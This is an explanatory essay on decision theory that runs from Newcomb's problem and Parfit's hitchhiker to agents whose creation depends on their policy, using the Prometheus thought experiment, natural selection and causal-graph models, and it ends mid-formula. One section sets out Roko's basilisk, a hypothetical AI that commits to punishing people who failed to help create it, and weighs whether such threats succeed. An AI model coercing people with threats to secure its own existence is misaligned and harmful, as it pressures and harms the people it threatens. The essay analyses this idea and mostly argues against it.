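# Agents Whose Creation Depends on Their Own Policy: Decision Theories and the Detection of Creators

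## Background: Newcomb's problem, policies and decision theories

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and how much it values the possible outcomes. An agent deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a weather forecast and a sense of how much it minds getting wet. The choice is harder when someone has already predicted the agent's decision and acted on that prediction. Philosophers have argued since 1969 about Newcomb's problem, in which the prediction determines how much money the agent will find in a box. In a related family of cases, the prediction determines whether the agent is created at all. Much of the reasoning is the same in both, and it is easier to learn from Newcomb's problem.

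### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick brought it to the attention of his field. An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or take both boxes ("two-boxing"). Some time earlier a predictor forecast what the agent would do. If the forecast was one-boxing, the predictor put the million in box B; if it was two-boxing, the predictor left box B empty. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, work through, the predictor has been right 99% of the time. The predictor has now left, and nothing the agent does can alter what is in the box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the four possible payoffs:

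| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One argument compares the payoffs within each column. Whichever forecast the predictor made, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one. Decision theorists say that one option dominates another if it is better in every possible state of the world. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) illustrates this by removing the back of box B, so that a friend of the agent can see inside but cannot signal. Whether the friend sees a million dollars or nothing, the friend knows that the agent would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

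The opposing argument starts from the predictor's record. An agent that takes only box B can be 99% confident that the predictor foresaw this choice, so its expected winnings are 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. An agent that takes both boxes has expected winnings of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

### Causal and evidential decision theory

These arguments belong to two rival theories of rational choice. In both theories, a rational agent maximises expected utility. For each option, the agent multiplies the value of every possible outcome by the probability of that outcome if the agent takes the option, then adds up the products. It chooses the option with the largest total. The theories differ in what "if" means in this calculation.

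Evidential decision theory evaluates acts using ordinary conditional probabilities. It ranks each act by how good the news would be if the agent learned that it had performed it. Causal decision theory ranks acts only by how good their effects would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a coin of unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, that is evidence that the second will too, but the first toss does not affect the second.

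In Newcomb's problem, an evidential agent expects $990,000 from one-boxing and $11,000 from two-boxing, so it takes one box. A causal agent reasons that its act has no influence on the contents of box B, so it uses the same probability *p* that the box is full for both options. One-boxing is then worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so the causal agent takes both boxes.

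Causal decision theorists admit that agents who follow their advice usually leave with $1,000 while evidential agents leave with a million. Their standard reply is that the predictor pays people to be irrational, and that such a bribe has no bearing on what rationality requires. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the comparison because the predictor responds to which boxes the agent will take, not to how the agent decides, so an agent using any method can collect the million by predictably taking one box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a middle position, on which a person who expects to face the problem should cultivate a disposition to one-box because that disposition earns the million, even though the act of one-boxing remains irrational. This tension between a rational disposition and an irrational act is tolerable while box B is opaque, but it gets worse when the agent can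 see inside.

### The transparent version and Parfit's hitchhiker

In the transparent Newcomb problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher (2006), box B is also transparent, so the agent knows what only the friend behind the box knew before. In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) cites a similar, earlier problem from the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, in which the subject opens the opaque box before deciding whether to take the extra thousand.

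The predictor needs a more careful rule here. Suppose an agent would take both boxes on seeing box B full and only box B on seeing it empty. Whether the predictor fills box B or leaves it empty, it breaks the rule "fill box B exactly when the agent ends up one-boxing". The rule therefore has to specify what the agent sees. The predictor puts the million in box B if and only if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind *on seeing both boxes full*.

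Suppose that the agent looks and sees the million. Causal and evidential decision theory both direct the agent to update on this before it compares its options. To update on an observation is to discard every possibility that the observation rules out and to rescale the probabilities of whatever remains. In symbols, where *V* is the amount the agent receives, an evidential agent compares

E(*V* | sees full, takes only B) = $1,000,000

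with

E(*V* | sees full, takes both) = $1,001,000.

A causal agent calculates the same two numbers, because it also rules out an empty box before working out what each act would cause. So each agent takes both boxes.

For the causal agent nothing has changed from the opaque version. The evidential agent has reversed its choice, and the reason is the update. Before looking, it would have regarded its own two-boxing as strong evidence that box B was empty. After looking, it is certain that box B is full, and two-boxing can no longer be bad news about the contents. The most it could indicate is that the predictor has made one of its rare mistakes. (The predictor has to be fallible for the question to make sense. If it never erred, no agent inclined to take both boxes would ever see a full one.)

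An accurate predictor foresees that causal and evidential agents would take both boxes if they saw the million, so it almost always leaves box B empty for them, and they get $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an evidential agent would pay for a blindfold to avoid learning what is in the box, which is odd for a rational agent. They also note that causal and evidential agents would both bind themselves in advance to take one box if they had enough warning.

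Two-boxing is nonetheless the more common view among philosophers. The argument for it is that an agent looking at a full box knows exactly what each option pays, and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares, defends two-boxing as the rational choice while granting that almost everyone who takes one box ends up with a million dollars. Greene reports that the philosopher Frank Arntzenius called people who favour one-boxing here "insane".

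In Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver who is very good at detecting lies offers a lift into the city if the agent promises to withdraw $1,000 on arrival and hand it over. Once the agent is safe in the city, the driver cannot enforce the deal, and both causal and evidential decision theory recommend keeping the money. The driver can tell in the desert that an agent following either theory would not pay, and so leaves it there.

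Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this has the same structure as the transparent Newcomb problem. Arriving in the city corresponds to seeing the full box, and paying the driver corresponds to leaving the $1,000 on the table. Yet some philosophers would pay the driver and also take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this difference comes from the framing, which draws attention to visible cash in one problem and to death in the desert and betraying a rescuer in the other. If the two problems do have the same structure, at least one of those intuitions must be given up, but the structure alone does not determine which.

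### Acts and policies

What the predictor and the driver respond to is easy to misdescribe. An act is something the agent does on one occasion, such as picking up both boxes. A policy is a complete rule that specifies what the agent does after every observation it might make. The transparent problem allows two observations (box B full or box B empty) and two responses to each, so there are four policies. If the predictor forecasts correctly, they turn out as follows:

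| If B is full, take | If B is empty, take | What the predictor puts in B | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| only B | only B | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| only B | both | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| both | only B | nothing | $0 |
| both | both | nothing | $1,000 |

The agent in the bottom row sees an empty box and takes $1,000. It never sees a full box, so it never two-boxes in front of one. But the box is empty because the agent would have two-boxed if it had been full. Similarly, the hitchhiker left in the desert never reaches the cash machine where it would have refused to pay. In both cases, the agent never uses the policy entry that determines its outcome.

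This requires nothing exotic, although it can look like an effect without a cause. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, which has its own source code, an input string containing all its memories and sensory data, and an output to choose. A deterministic program has a definite output for each input, including inputs it never receives. Anyone with a copy of the code can run it on the input "box B is full" and see the output, whether or not the original ever faces a full box.

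The predictor doesn't need a perfect copy of the agent either. Yudkowsky and Soares say it could use a mental model of the agent or a page of notes, and they compare predictor and agent to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. The calculators may differ in design, but if both work, both return 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048. They agree without exchanging a signal, and the prediction can likewise match the agent's choice without a signal travelling back in time.

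The distinction between acts and policies also helps explain why the dispute over Newcomb's problem has lasted. Greene describes it as a disagreement about which variable to change in an experiment. If we hold the predictor's forecast fixed and vary only the act, two-boxing always yields $1,000 more, in both the opaque and the transparent versions. If we instead vary the agent's decision theory and let the predictor respond to each kind of agent, the agents whose theory recommends one-boxing end up far richer. Both results are correct, but people still disagree about which experiment measures the rationality of a choice, and calculating more payoffs won't settle that.

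Updateless decision theory, which grew out of Dai's post, evaluates policies. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) formalises it with an agent that finds the policy with the highest expected utility before taking any observation into account, then does what that policy prescribes for the observation it makes.

### An agent whose existence is at stake

In a variant of Newcomb's problem, the agent's existence is at stake instead of the million dollars. Let G be an agent, and let H be another agent that can create G, refuse to create it, or interfere with its creation. H predicts G's policy and uses that prediction to decide whether G will exist. H might be an engineer choosing which of several programs to run, or a god choosing among blueprints for human embryos, like Prometheus in the LessWrong post *You're in Newcomb's Box*.

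G's position resembles that of the agent looking at a full box. By the time G can deliberate, it already exists, and acting against H's prediction will not undo its creation, just as two-boxing does not remove a million dollars the agent can already see. But G differs from Newcomb's agent in two ways. First, if Newcomb's predictor expects the agent to take both boxes, the agent can still get $1,000 by doing so, whereas if H declines to create G, G receives nothing and makes no choices. Second, Newcomb's agent knows from the outset that there is a predictor and what rule it follows, while G may start out knowing neither.

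If H created G because of a prediction about how G would behave, what G should do depends on whether G should treat its own existence as settled before comparing its options, and on how G values a world in which it was never created. To work out that H is responsible for its existence, G would have to find, in its model of the world, an agent that could have prevented G's existence by acting differently. If H's decision depended on G's policy, that model must also include worlds in which G has a different policy even though it was never created.

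## How an agent's creation can depend on its policy

### The Prometheus case

The 2011 post *You're in Newcomb's Box* puts the reader in G's position. Omega, a wise and trustworthy being, offers two boxes with $100 in each. The reader may take both boxes or only box B, and the choice has no consequences beyond the money. Omega then reveals that a god called Prometheus made the reader. Prometheus had many blueprints for human embryos. He created the embryos that he guessed would grow into people who would take only box B in exactly this situation, and filed the other blueprints away. His guesses were very good, though not perfect.

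Prometheus is H in this story. He has finished his work by the time Omega speaks, and he will not punish anyone who proves him wrong. According to the post, readers will disagree about what to do. Some will take both boxes because they know they exist whatever they choose. Some would hate to stop existing but wouldn't mind never having existed, so Prometheus's rule doesn't worry them. Others will take one box for the same reasons they would in Newcomb's problem.

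The case resembles the transparent Newcomb problem, except that nobody exists to choose in the losing branch, so everyone who faces the choice has already passed the test. An embryo that Prometheus never creates observes nothing, so G's policy only has to specify what G does when Omega explains the situation. That leaves two policies to compare, instead of the four in the transparent Newcomb problem.

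Some versions of transparent Newcomb require the agent to take only box B even when it can see that box B is empty, which critics find absurd. A commenter on the post pointed out that this complaint doesn't apply to Prometheus, because nobody ever sees the equivalent of an empty box.

### Putting a value on each policy

To compare G's policies before anyone knows whether G will exist, we need a value for the branch in which it doesn't. Let π be a policy. Let c(π) be the chance that H creates G if G's policy is π, let u(π) be G's utility if H creates it, and let u₀ be the value of non-existence, meaning the utility that G's own utility function gives to a world in which G is never created. The value of the policy is then

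V(π) = c(π)u(π) + (1 − c(π))u₀.

u₀ makes sense even if nobody experiences the second branch. People have preferences about what happens after they die, and G can likewise have preferences about a world without G. If G cares only about its own life and money, u₀ might be zero, but if G cares about other people, u₀ depends on how they would fare without it.

In most decisions c is the same for every policy. The formula then ranks policies by u(π) alone (provided c isn't zero), and G can ignore how it came to exist. Creation is policy-contingent when c differs from one policy to another.

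To put numbers on the Prometheus case, suppose that existing is worth 1,000 to G apart from the money, that each dollar is worth 1, and that u₀ = 0. Suppose also that Prometheus predicts correctly 90% of the time for each kind of embryo.

| G's policy | Chance that H creates G | G's utility if created | G's utility if not created |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | 0.9 | 1,100 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 0.1 | 1,200 | 0 |

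Prometheus mistakenly rejects a tenth of the one-boxers and mistakenly creates a tenth of the two-boxers. If he chose from equal numbers of each, one in ten of the people he created would take both boxes. So G can exist and take both boxes without contradiction.

The formula also separates how likely a policy makes G's existence from how good that existence would be. Aris Katsaris, commenting on the post, imagined a Prometheus who creates only those he expects to choose "horrible self-mutilation" over a million dollars. The chances of creation can stay the same, but u(π) is far lower for the policy that Prometheus rewards. If u(π) falls below u₀, a higher chance of creation makes that policy worse. An agent that ranks policies by V will therefore not accept every condition that a creator might set.

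### Conditions, vetoes and threats

H need not be a god. In a comment, the post's author agreed that parents would have made a good example. Some parents have had well-founded confidence about how a child would turn out, and would not have had the child otherwise. In the same comment, the author observed that the argument suggests a way to make an AI want to fulfil its creators' intentions.

In another arrangement, G will come into existence unless H interferes. Suppose a company is about to start G, a program, and an inspector who has read its code can cancel the launch. She cancels it if she predicts that G will not behave in a certain way. The formula is the same, with c(π) as the chance that she does not cancel. But if the inspector is too busy to make a prediction, G exists anyway, whereas a Prometheus who is too busy creates nobody. An unused veto may also leave no trace, which makes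 its holder harder for G to identify afterwards.

In both of these arrangements H sets the terms, but G could also set terms for H by adopting a policy of punishing anyone who could have helped to create G and didn't. This is the idea behind *Roko's basilisk*, a thought experiment that a user called Roko posted on LessWrong in 2010. He suggested that a future AI, even a benevolent one, might commit to punishing people who knew about the dangers facing humanity but did not give all they could towards preventing them. People who foresaw the punishment would then have a reason to help create the AI.

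The threat is meant to raise c(π) by frightening H, but it also lowers u(π), because punishing people uses resources that G could spend on something else. If H would not give in, the threat lowers u(π) without raising c(π).

Most objections to Roko's argument are reasons to expect that H would not give in. Once G exists, punishing H cannot change when or whether G came to exist. If G follows causal decision theory, it will therefore not punish H, and an H who could read G's code would know this. This objection is weaker if G keeps commitments it would have wanted to make, but even then G would do best if H believed the threat and G never had to carry it out. H would need very detailed knowledge of G to be sure that the threat was real. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to be blackmailed in this way even if they were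 trying to be. H could also adopt a policy of ignoring threats while still accepting bargains that benefit both sides, which would give G no reason to threaten H. Yudkowsky thought that a well-designed agent would do this, though when he first replied to Roko he conceded that nobody had yet proved it formally.

### Which links count

The symbol c(π) is ambiguous. It could mean how often agents with policy π are in fact created, or how likely H would be to create G if G's policy were π and everything that doesn't depend on the policy stayed the same. The two are equal for a Prometheus who works out what each embryo would do, but they can differ greatly for other sources of G's existence. Much of the argument over the 2011 post is about which of the two matters.

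**A maker who simulates G.** The link between G's policy and its creation is tightest when H runs a detailed simulation of G facing the choice. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that a predictor could reach, say, 99.99% accuracy about human choices only by this method, since a decision may depend on whether a particular memory surfaces or a pencil breaks. Neal assumes a functionalist view of consciousness, on which a mind depends on how its parts work together and not on what they are made of. On that view the simulation is conscious, and someone facing the boxes cannot tell whether they are the simulation or the original. If they are the simulation, their choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Neal concludes that even causal decision theory can then recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

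Commenters on the 2011 post had proposed the same reading of the Prometheus case, in which G might be a simulation that Prometheus is running to decide whether to create the real G. This gives G an ordinary causal influence over the outcome, but it also changes the problem. The simulated G now makes a choice in the losing branch, and it has a reason to please Prometheus only if it cares whether he creates someone else just like it. Katsaris accepted that many people would care about this, but said that he would not.

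A less accurate predictor can work without simulating anyone. Neal describes a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in their churches, their books, their diets and perhaps in how they approach Newcomb's problem. A predictor with access to church membership lists or bowling scores might be right 80% of the time. Neal argues that people in this town should take both boxes. Someone's background could have influenced both their choice and the data behind the prediction in countless ways, but taking only one box never changes how much money the boxes contain. An evidential decision theorist would disagree, because taking only one box is still evidence that the predictor put money in it. If Neal is right, we would need to know how Prometheus makes his predictions, and not just that he is correct 90% of the time, to say what G should do.

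**An ancestor who used the same procedure.** Suppose G's parent faced a decision, such as whether to have a child, and made it with the same procedure that G now uses for a similar decision. The parent made no prediction about G, but would have had no child if the procedure had given a different answer. Critics of functional decision theory use a case of this kind, called Procreation, against it.

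Two runs of the same procedure on the same inputs must agree, even though nothing here models G. How much this matters depends on how alike the runs are. Neal makes a similar point about the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people must each decide, without communicating, whether to cooperate or betray the other. In his version they are two embezzlers, Alice and Sue. Sue's choice is some evidence about Alice's, but it is equally good evidence about the choice of any other embezzler of the same type. Neal regards this as a weaker connection than an individual prediction and doesn't think it gives Alice a reason to cooperate. A parent who merely tends to think as G does is in Sue's position, but the connection would be much harder to dismiss if the parent ran exactly the same program as G.

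Another difficulty is that G knows what its parent decided. One commenter on the 2011 post considered a version of Newcomb's problem in which the box contains a million dollars if the agent's parents were one-boxers, and the agent has a 95% chance of choosing as they did. If only one-boxers have children, then an agent that exists can be certain that its parents were one-boxers and that the box is full. The 5% who take both boxes get an extra $1,000. A reply pointed out that the same reasoning would lead to two-boxing in every version of transparent Newcomb. The calculation is correct if G updates on its own existence, but it can't show that G should do so.

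**Natural selection.** The second half of the post applies the argument to the reader's actual origins. Evolution, which the post nicknames Azathoth, has no foresight, but people often explain its products by their later effects, as when they say we have eyebrows because they keep sweat out of our eyes. According to the post, a one-boxer should take this kind of explanation literally. If box B contains a million dollars "because" the agent will leave box A alone, then the reader exists "because" the reader will have many children. Anyone who takes one box, or pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, should apparently also try to have as many descendants as possible, even when that requires cheating or worse.

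The post does not endorse this conclusion and asks readers to refute it, but it tries to answer two easy objections. One is that humans no longer live in the environment where they evolved. The post replies that evolution hasn't stopped, and that a reader whose parents had no inclination to have children would almost certainly not exist. The other is that nobody can bargain with a mindless process. The post replies that Newcomb's problem would be no different if a law of physics filled the boxes.

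The post also says that an agent should weigh a lower chance of having existed against everything else it values. To see how much the formula would require an agent to sacrifice, suppose that existing is worth 1,000, that u₀ = 0, and that some policy of having more children raises c from 0.500 to 0.501 but lowers the value of existing by *k*. The policy is worth adopting if 0.501 × (1,000 − *k*) is more than 500, so *k* must be less than about 2. These figures are invented, but they show that a weak link between policy and creation could justify only a small sacrifice. They don't establish whether natural selection provides any link of the right kind.

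### Evolution and the smoking lesion

One commenter replied that the evolutionary argument has the structure of the smoking lesion problem, not Newcomb's problem. In that problem, as the Alignment Forum's page *Smoking Lesion* states it, smoking and lung cancer are strongly correlated, but only because a genetic lesion tends to cause both. Among people with the lesion, smokers get cancer no more often than non-smokers, and the same is true among people without it. Someone who would enjoy smoking, and would prefer to smoke whether or not they have cancer, has to decide whether to smoke.

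A made-up example shows why the theories disagree. Suppose that half the population has the lesion. Of those who have it, 80% smoke and 50% get cancer. Of those who don't, 20% smoke and 1% get cancer. Then 80% of smokers have the lesion, and a smoker's chance of cancer is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 40.2%. For non-smokers, it is 10.8%. But 25.5% of the population would get cancer whether everyone smoked or no one did. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) explains that statisticians call this confounding. Evidential decision theory uses the conditional probabilities, 40.2% and 10.8%, and so seems to advise against smoking. Causal decision theory uses the probabilities under an intervention that makes everyone smoke or makes everyone abstain. Both are 25.5%, so it recommends smoking.

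The commenter matched the parts of the two problems as follows:

| Smoking lesion | The evolutionary argument |
|---|---|
| Smoking | Acting virtuously, against one's evolved drives |
| Not smoking | Giving in to those drives and having more children |
| Having the lesion | Carrying genes that favour virtue, and so having had a smaller chance of being born |

If this is right, G's good behaviour might be a sign of genes that made G's birth less likely, but it does not affect whether G was born. An agent can ignore Azathoth if it follows any decision theory that recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion problem.

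Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, is meant to recommend both taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion problem. Its advice rests on subjunctive dependence, their term for the relation between two distant calculators that give the same answer because they perform the same calculation. Newcomb's predictor works out what the agent's decision procedure would output, so the contents of the box depend on that output. The lesion only affects whether the agent likes smoking, and whether the agent has it does not depend on what their decision procedure outputs. A causal agent can use the same causal graph for both problems, with the labels changed, while a functional agent needs two different graphs.

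Some evidential decision theorists would smoke too. As *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) recounts, Ellery Eells argued that a common cause like the lesion can influence a choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires. An agent that notices its own craving already has whatever evidence the craving provides, and smoking adds no more. This argument, known as the tickle defence, would resolve the Azathoth problem, but it also leads to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so it doesn't help anyone who wants to treat the two cases differently.

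Another commenter on the 2011 post accepted that the important question is whether the earlier event is linked to a single urge or to the agent's entire decision-making process, but thought that evolution belongs with Newcomb's problem because genes also influence how people reason about having children. If a gene led its carriers to decide against reproducing, ancestors with that gene would have left no descendants. The reply was that G's ancestors did reproduce, whatever genes they carried. Whether G's genes were passed on before G doesn't depend on what G decides, though whether they are passed on after G does.

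Evolution also differs from Prometheus in that it never models the individual. Natural selection contains no computation resembling G's deliberation, and a person's childlessness affects selection only once that person has died without children. Genes become more or less common because of what past carriers did in their own circumstances. Hardly any of G's ancestors can have asked whether they should have children in order to have existed, so a decision G reaches by asking this tells us almost nothing about theirs.

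This reply doesn't work for every conceivable species. One commenter described a planet where conditions stay the same for a vast number of generations and no messages pass between them. Someone living there could reasonably suppose that their ancestors had reasoned the same way and acted on it. But then the link would come from the ancestors using the same procedure, and natural selection would add nothing to it. Humans may have weak links of this kind when they act on very simple considerations that their ancestors shared. For more deliberate choices, the smoking lesion seems the better comparison.

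### Building the dependence into a model

Standard models of decision-making cannot represent an agent's creation depending on its policy. In a Markov decision process, the usual framework for reinforcement learning (training an agent through rewards), what happens next depends only on the current state and the action the agent takes. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) defines a more general model, the Newcomblike decision process. It has sets of states and actions, a transition function *T*, a reward function *R* and a discount factor for later rewards. Both functions take the agent's whole policy as an extra input, so the next state is drawn from *T*(*s*, *a*, π), where *s* is the state, *a* the action and π the policy. Both are defined even for actions that the policy never takes.

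Their version of Newcomb's problem has one state and two actions. Let *p* be the probability that the policy takes one box, and let the predictor fill box B with that same probability. One-boxing pays 10 if the box is full and 0 if it is empty, while two-boxing pays 15 or 5. For any fixed policy, one-boxing has an expected reward of 10*p* and two-boxing has 10*p* + 5, so two-boxing is always better by 5. The expected reward of the policy as a whole is

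*p* × 10*p* + (1 − *p*) × (10*p* + 5) = 5 + 5*p*,

which is highest when the agent always takes one box. The best policy consists entirely of an action that looks worse than the alternative at the moment of choice.

The Prometheus case fits the same format with three states, "blueprint", "created" and "never created". From "blueprint" the process moves to "created" with probability c(π) and otherwise to "never created", where the reward is u₀ and actions have no effect. Without discounting, the expected reward is V(π). An ordinary Markov decision process can't represent this transition, because it happens before G acts.

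Bell and colleagues also show that such dependence causes problems for agents that learn from experience. They study agents that estimate each action's value from past rewards and increasingly choose whichever looks best. If such an agent keeps exploring and settles on a policy, every action in that policy must be optimal *given* that policy. In their Newcomb's problem, only the policy of always taking both boxes meets this requirement, so the agent cannot settle on the best policy. A learner in Prometheus's world would face a further difficulty, because it would gather data about the boxes only in the runs where Prometheus created it.

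None of this requires a god or a superhuman predictor. Their example is a self-driving car that other drivers cut in front of because it is known to drive cautiously. The car's policy of careful driving causes this, not any single careful manoeuvre.

A Newcomblike decision process shows that an outcome depends on the policy, but not how. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses graphs that also show how. An ordinary causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly affects another. A mechanised causal graph adds a second node for each variable, which represents the rule that determines how the variable behaves. If D is the agent's decision, D̃ is the agent's decision rule. An arrow can run from D̃ to the predictor's rule, and another from there to the prediction, so the prediction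 can depend on what the agent would do without depending on what it does.

MacDermott and colleagues recommend this for every problem in which an agent sees the result of a prediction about itself. Otherwise the graph contains a loop, because the decision and the prediction affect each other. The need is even clearer in the Prometheus case, because G never decides anything if H files the blueprint away, and a forecast that depended on D would then have nothing to depend on. If the arrow starts from D̃ instead, the path is D̃ → forecast → C → D, where C is whether H creates G, and there is no loop.

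For a maker who simulates G, there is a path in the diagram from D̃ to C. For natural selection, genes affect both C and G's inclinations, but no path leads from D̃ to C. For the ancestor who used the same procedure, whether there is a path depends on what it means to change G's rule. MacDermott and colleagues discuss the parallel case of two agents with identical source code. If changing one agent's rule means altering what that copy physically does, the other copy is unaffected, and their shared code is merely a common cause. If it means supposing that the code itself yields a different rule wherever it runs, then both copies change. They call this second kind of dependence logical causality, and warn that nobody yet has a theory of how an agent could discover, even in principle, what follows from such a change.

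Decision theories can use the same graph in different ways. MacDermott and colleagues classify them by two features. The first is whether the theory considers an option by conditioning on it, by intervening in a causal graph, or by intervening in a graph of logical causality. The second is whether it evaluates single decisions given what the agent has observed, or whole decision rules without conditioning on any observation. In the Prometheus case, G has observed that C happened, so a theory that conditions on observations takes G's existence as given before it compares taking one box with taking two.

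## Decision theories that take the agent's existence as given

Causal and evidential decision theory both direct G to update on its own existence before it compares its options. With the chances and payoffs of the Prometheus example, the policy of taking only box B is worth 0.9 × 1,100 = 990 before any update, and the policy of taking both boxes is worth 0.1 × 1,200 = 120. After the update, the branch in which Prometheus files the blueprint away has probability zero, and G compares

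E(*U* | created, takes only B) = 1,100

with

E(*U* | created, takes both) = 1,200.

The chance of creation no longer affects the choice. This would still be true if Prometheus were right 99.9% of the time, or if G valued its existence at a billion, because existing adds the same amount to both lines. The lines differ only by the $100 in box A, so G takes both boxes.

### Why causal and evidential theory agree here

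In the opaque Newcomb problem, the evidential agent takes one box because its act is evidence about something it doesn't yet know. G is already certain that Prometheus created it, so taking both boxes can't be bad news about whether he did. But if Prometheus considered equal numbers of one-boxers and two-boxers, nine in ten of the people he created are one-boxers, so a G that takes both boxes learns that it is one of his mistakes. This makes no difference to G's utility unless G minds being a mistake.

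The causal agent would take both boxes even without updating on its own existence. Neither act affects what Prometheus did, so the agent would use the same probability *p* of having been created for both acts. It would compare 1,100*p* for one-boxing with 1,200*p* for two-boxing, and two-boxing is better for every *p* above zero. An evidential agent that failed to update would compare 990 for one-boxing with 120 for two-boxing and take one box.

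The two theories therefore agree only because the evidential agent knows that it exists. An evidential agent facing transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold, but G cannot avoid knowing that it exists.

### Existing agents and possible agents

The best argument for taking both boxes is that G can choose whether to leave with $100 or $200, but not whether to exist. Even a G that values its existence above everything else does not protect it by giving up $100. And every two-boxer who exists is $100 richer than every one-boxer who exists.

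Among the agents who exist in the Prometheus case, two-boxers have more money than one-boxers. Two-boxers can't say this about Newcomb's original problem, where one-boxers ask them why, if they are so rational, they aren't rich.

Two-boxers can also give the general reply to the argument from success set out in *Why one-box?*. What an agent wins in Newcomb's problem depends partly on its decision and partly on what type of agent it was when the predictor examined it, so the type that wins may not be the type that makes the winning decision. The effects of type and decision are easy to separate in the Prometheus case, because G's type accounts for its creation and its decision accounts for the extra $100.

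The comparison looks very different if it includes the people Prometheus decided not to create. Suppose that he had 1,000 blueprints of each type:

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprints | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People created | 900 | 100 |
| Average utility of the people created | 1,100 | 1,200 |
| Average utility over all blueprints | 990 | 120 |

Both averages are correct, and a medical example shows why someone might prefer either. Suppose one treatment kills nine patients in ten but leaves the survivors slightly fitter than a safer treatment does. A patient who has yet to choose would be foolish to compare only the survivors' fitness, but someone who has already survived can ignore the death rate when deciding what to do next. Two-boxers think G is in the survivor's position, while one-boxers think G should choose as it would have wanted to before the outcome was known.

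The argument from success can't settle which of them is right, because it requires choosing whether to count only the people Prometheus created, which already updates on existence, or to count the blueprints, which doesn't. The count over blueprints also depends on the value of non-existence, which the table sets at zero. If that value is above 1,087.5, this count favours two-boxing, because G then loses little when Prometheus rejects it.

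### Committing before one exists

Causal and evidential decision theorists often say that an agent who expects to face a problem like transparent Newcomb should bind itself beforehand. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defended a general version of this reply in 2004. Meacham (2010) calls it the Binding Principle in *Binding and Its Consequences*. Under this principle, a theory's counterintuitive result does not count against it if the result arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. An agent can bind itself in this sense if it now has an extra option that leads directly to the outcome some plan would have produced.

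One of Arntzenius's examples shows how an agent can avoid losses from updating by binding itself beforehand. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win. If an evidential agent hears "you will win", it prefers the Red Sox because it would win $2 instead of $1. If it hears "you will lose", it also prefers the Red Sox because it would lose $1 instead of $2. So it always bets on the Red Sox and can expect to lose $7 over the series. A causal agent ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees and can expect to gain $7. An evidential agent that could bind itself before the predictor spoke would also commit to the Yankees and could expect the same gain.

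Binding helps a causal agent less. Meacham considers a Newcomb predictor who makes its prediction before the agent is born. Nothing the agent does, including binding itself, can affect that prediction, so a causal agent still takes both boxes and gets $1,000. An evidential agent that has not yet seen the boxes can still bind itself to take only the opaque box, because doing so is evidence that the predictor put money in it.

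Both fail in Prometheus, because G can bind itself only once it exists. If G considers a binding act in its first second of existence, it again compares 1,100 with 1,200 and, if it binds itself at all, commits to taking both boxes.

In a footnote, Meacham discusses a similar problem in which the agent's initial degrees of belief already encode what the boxes contain. An evidential agent then takes both boxes even if it can bind itself. Meacham doesn't count this against evidential theory. He thinks the argument from success has force when an agent expects one act to make it richer but does the other, whereas this agent never expects one-boxing to make it rich. The same defence can be made for a G that has been certain of its existence from the start.

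Someone might restate the argument using the objective chances of each outcome instead of the agent's own expectations. Meacham replies that an agent who knows those chances but whose initial credences differ from them has already made a mistake. This reply doesn't work well for G. G can know that Prometheus had only a 10% chance of creating a two-boxer and still be certain, without any mistake, that he created G, because G has learned the outcome.

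Meacham himself rejects the Binding Principle. An agent who can bind itself faces a different decision problem, with more options, and good results there don't excuse bad results in the original problem. For most agents, appealing to binding amounts to saying that they would have done well in another situation, but G could have been in that situation only if it had existed before its own creation.

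### Whose prior standpoint?

An agent might instead do what it would have bound itself to do, whether or not it ever had the chance. Meacham (2009), in a preprint of *Binding and Its Consequences*, constructs a rule of this kind under the name "committal" decision theory. Later writers call it cohesive decision theory. The rule ranks complete strategies, each of which assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face. The value of a strategy *S* is

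Σ *ic*(*w* : *S*) × *iu*(*w*),

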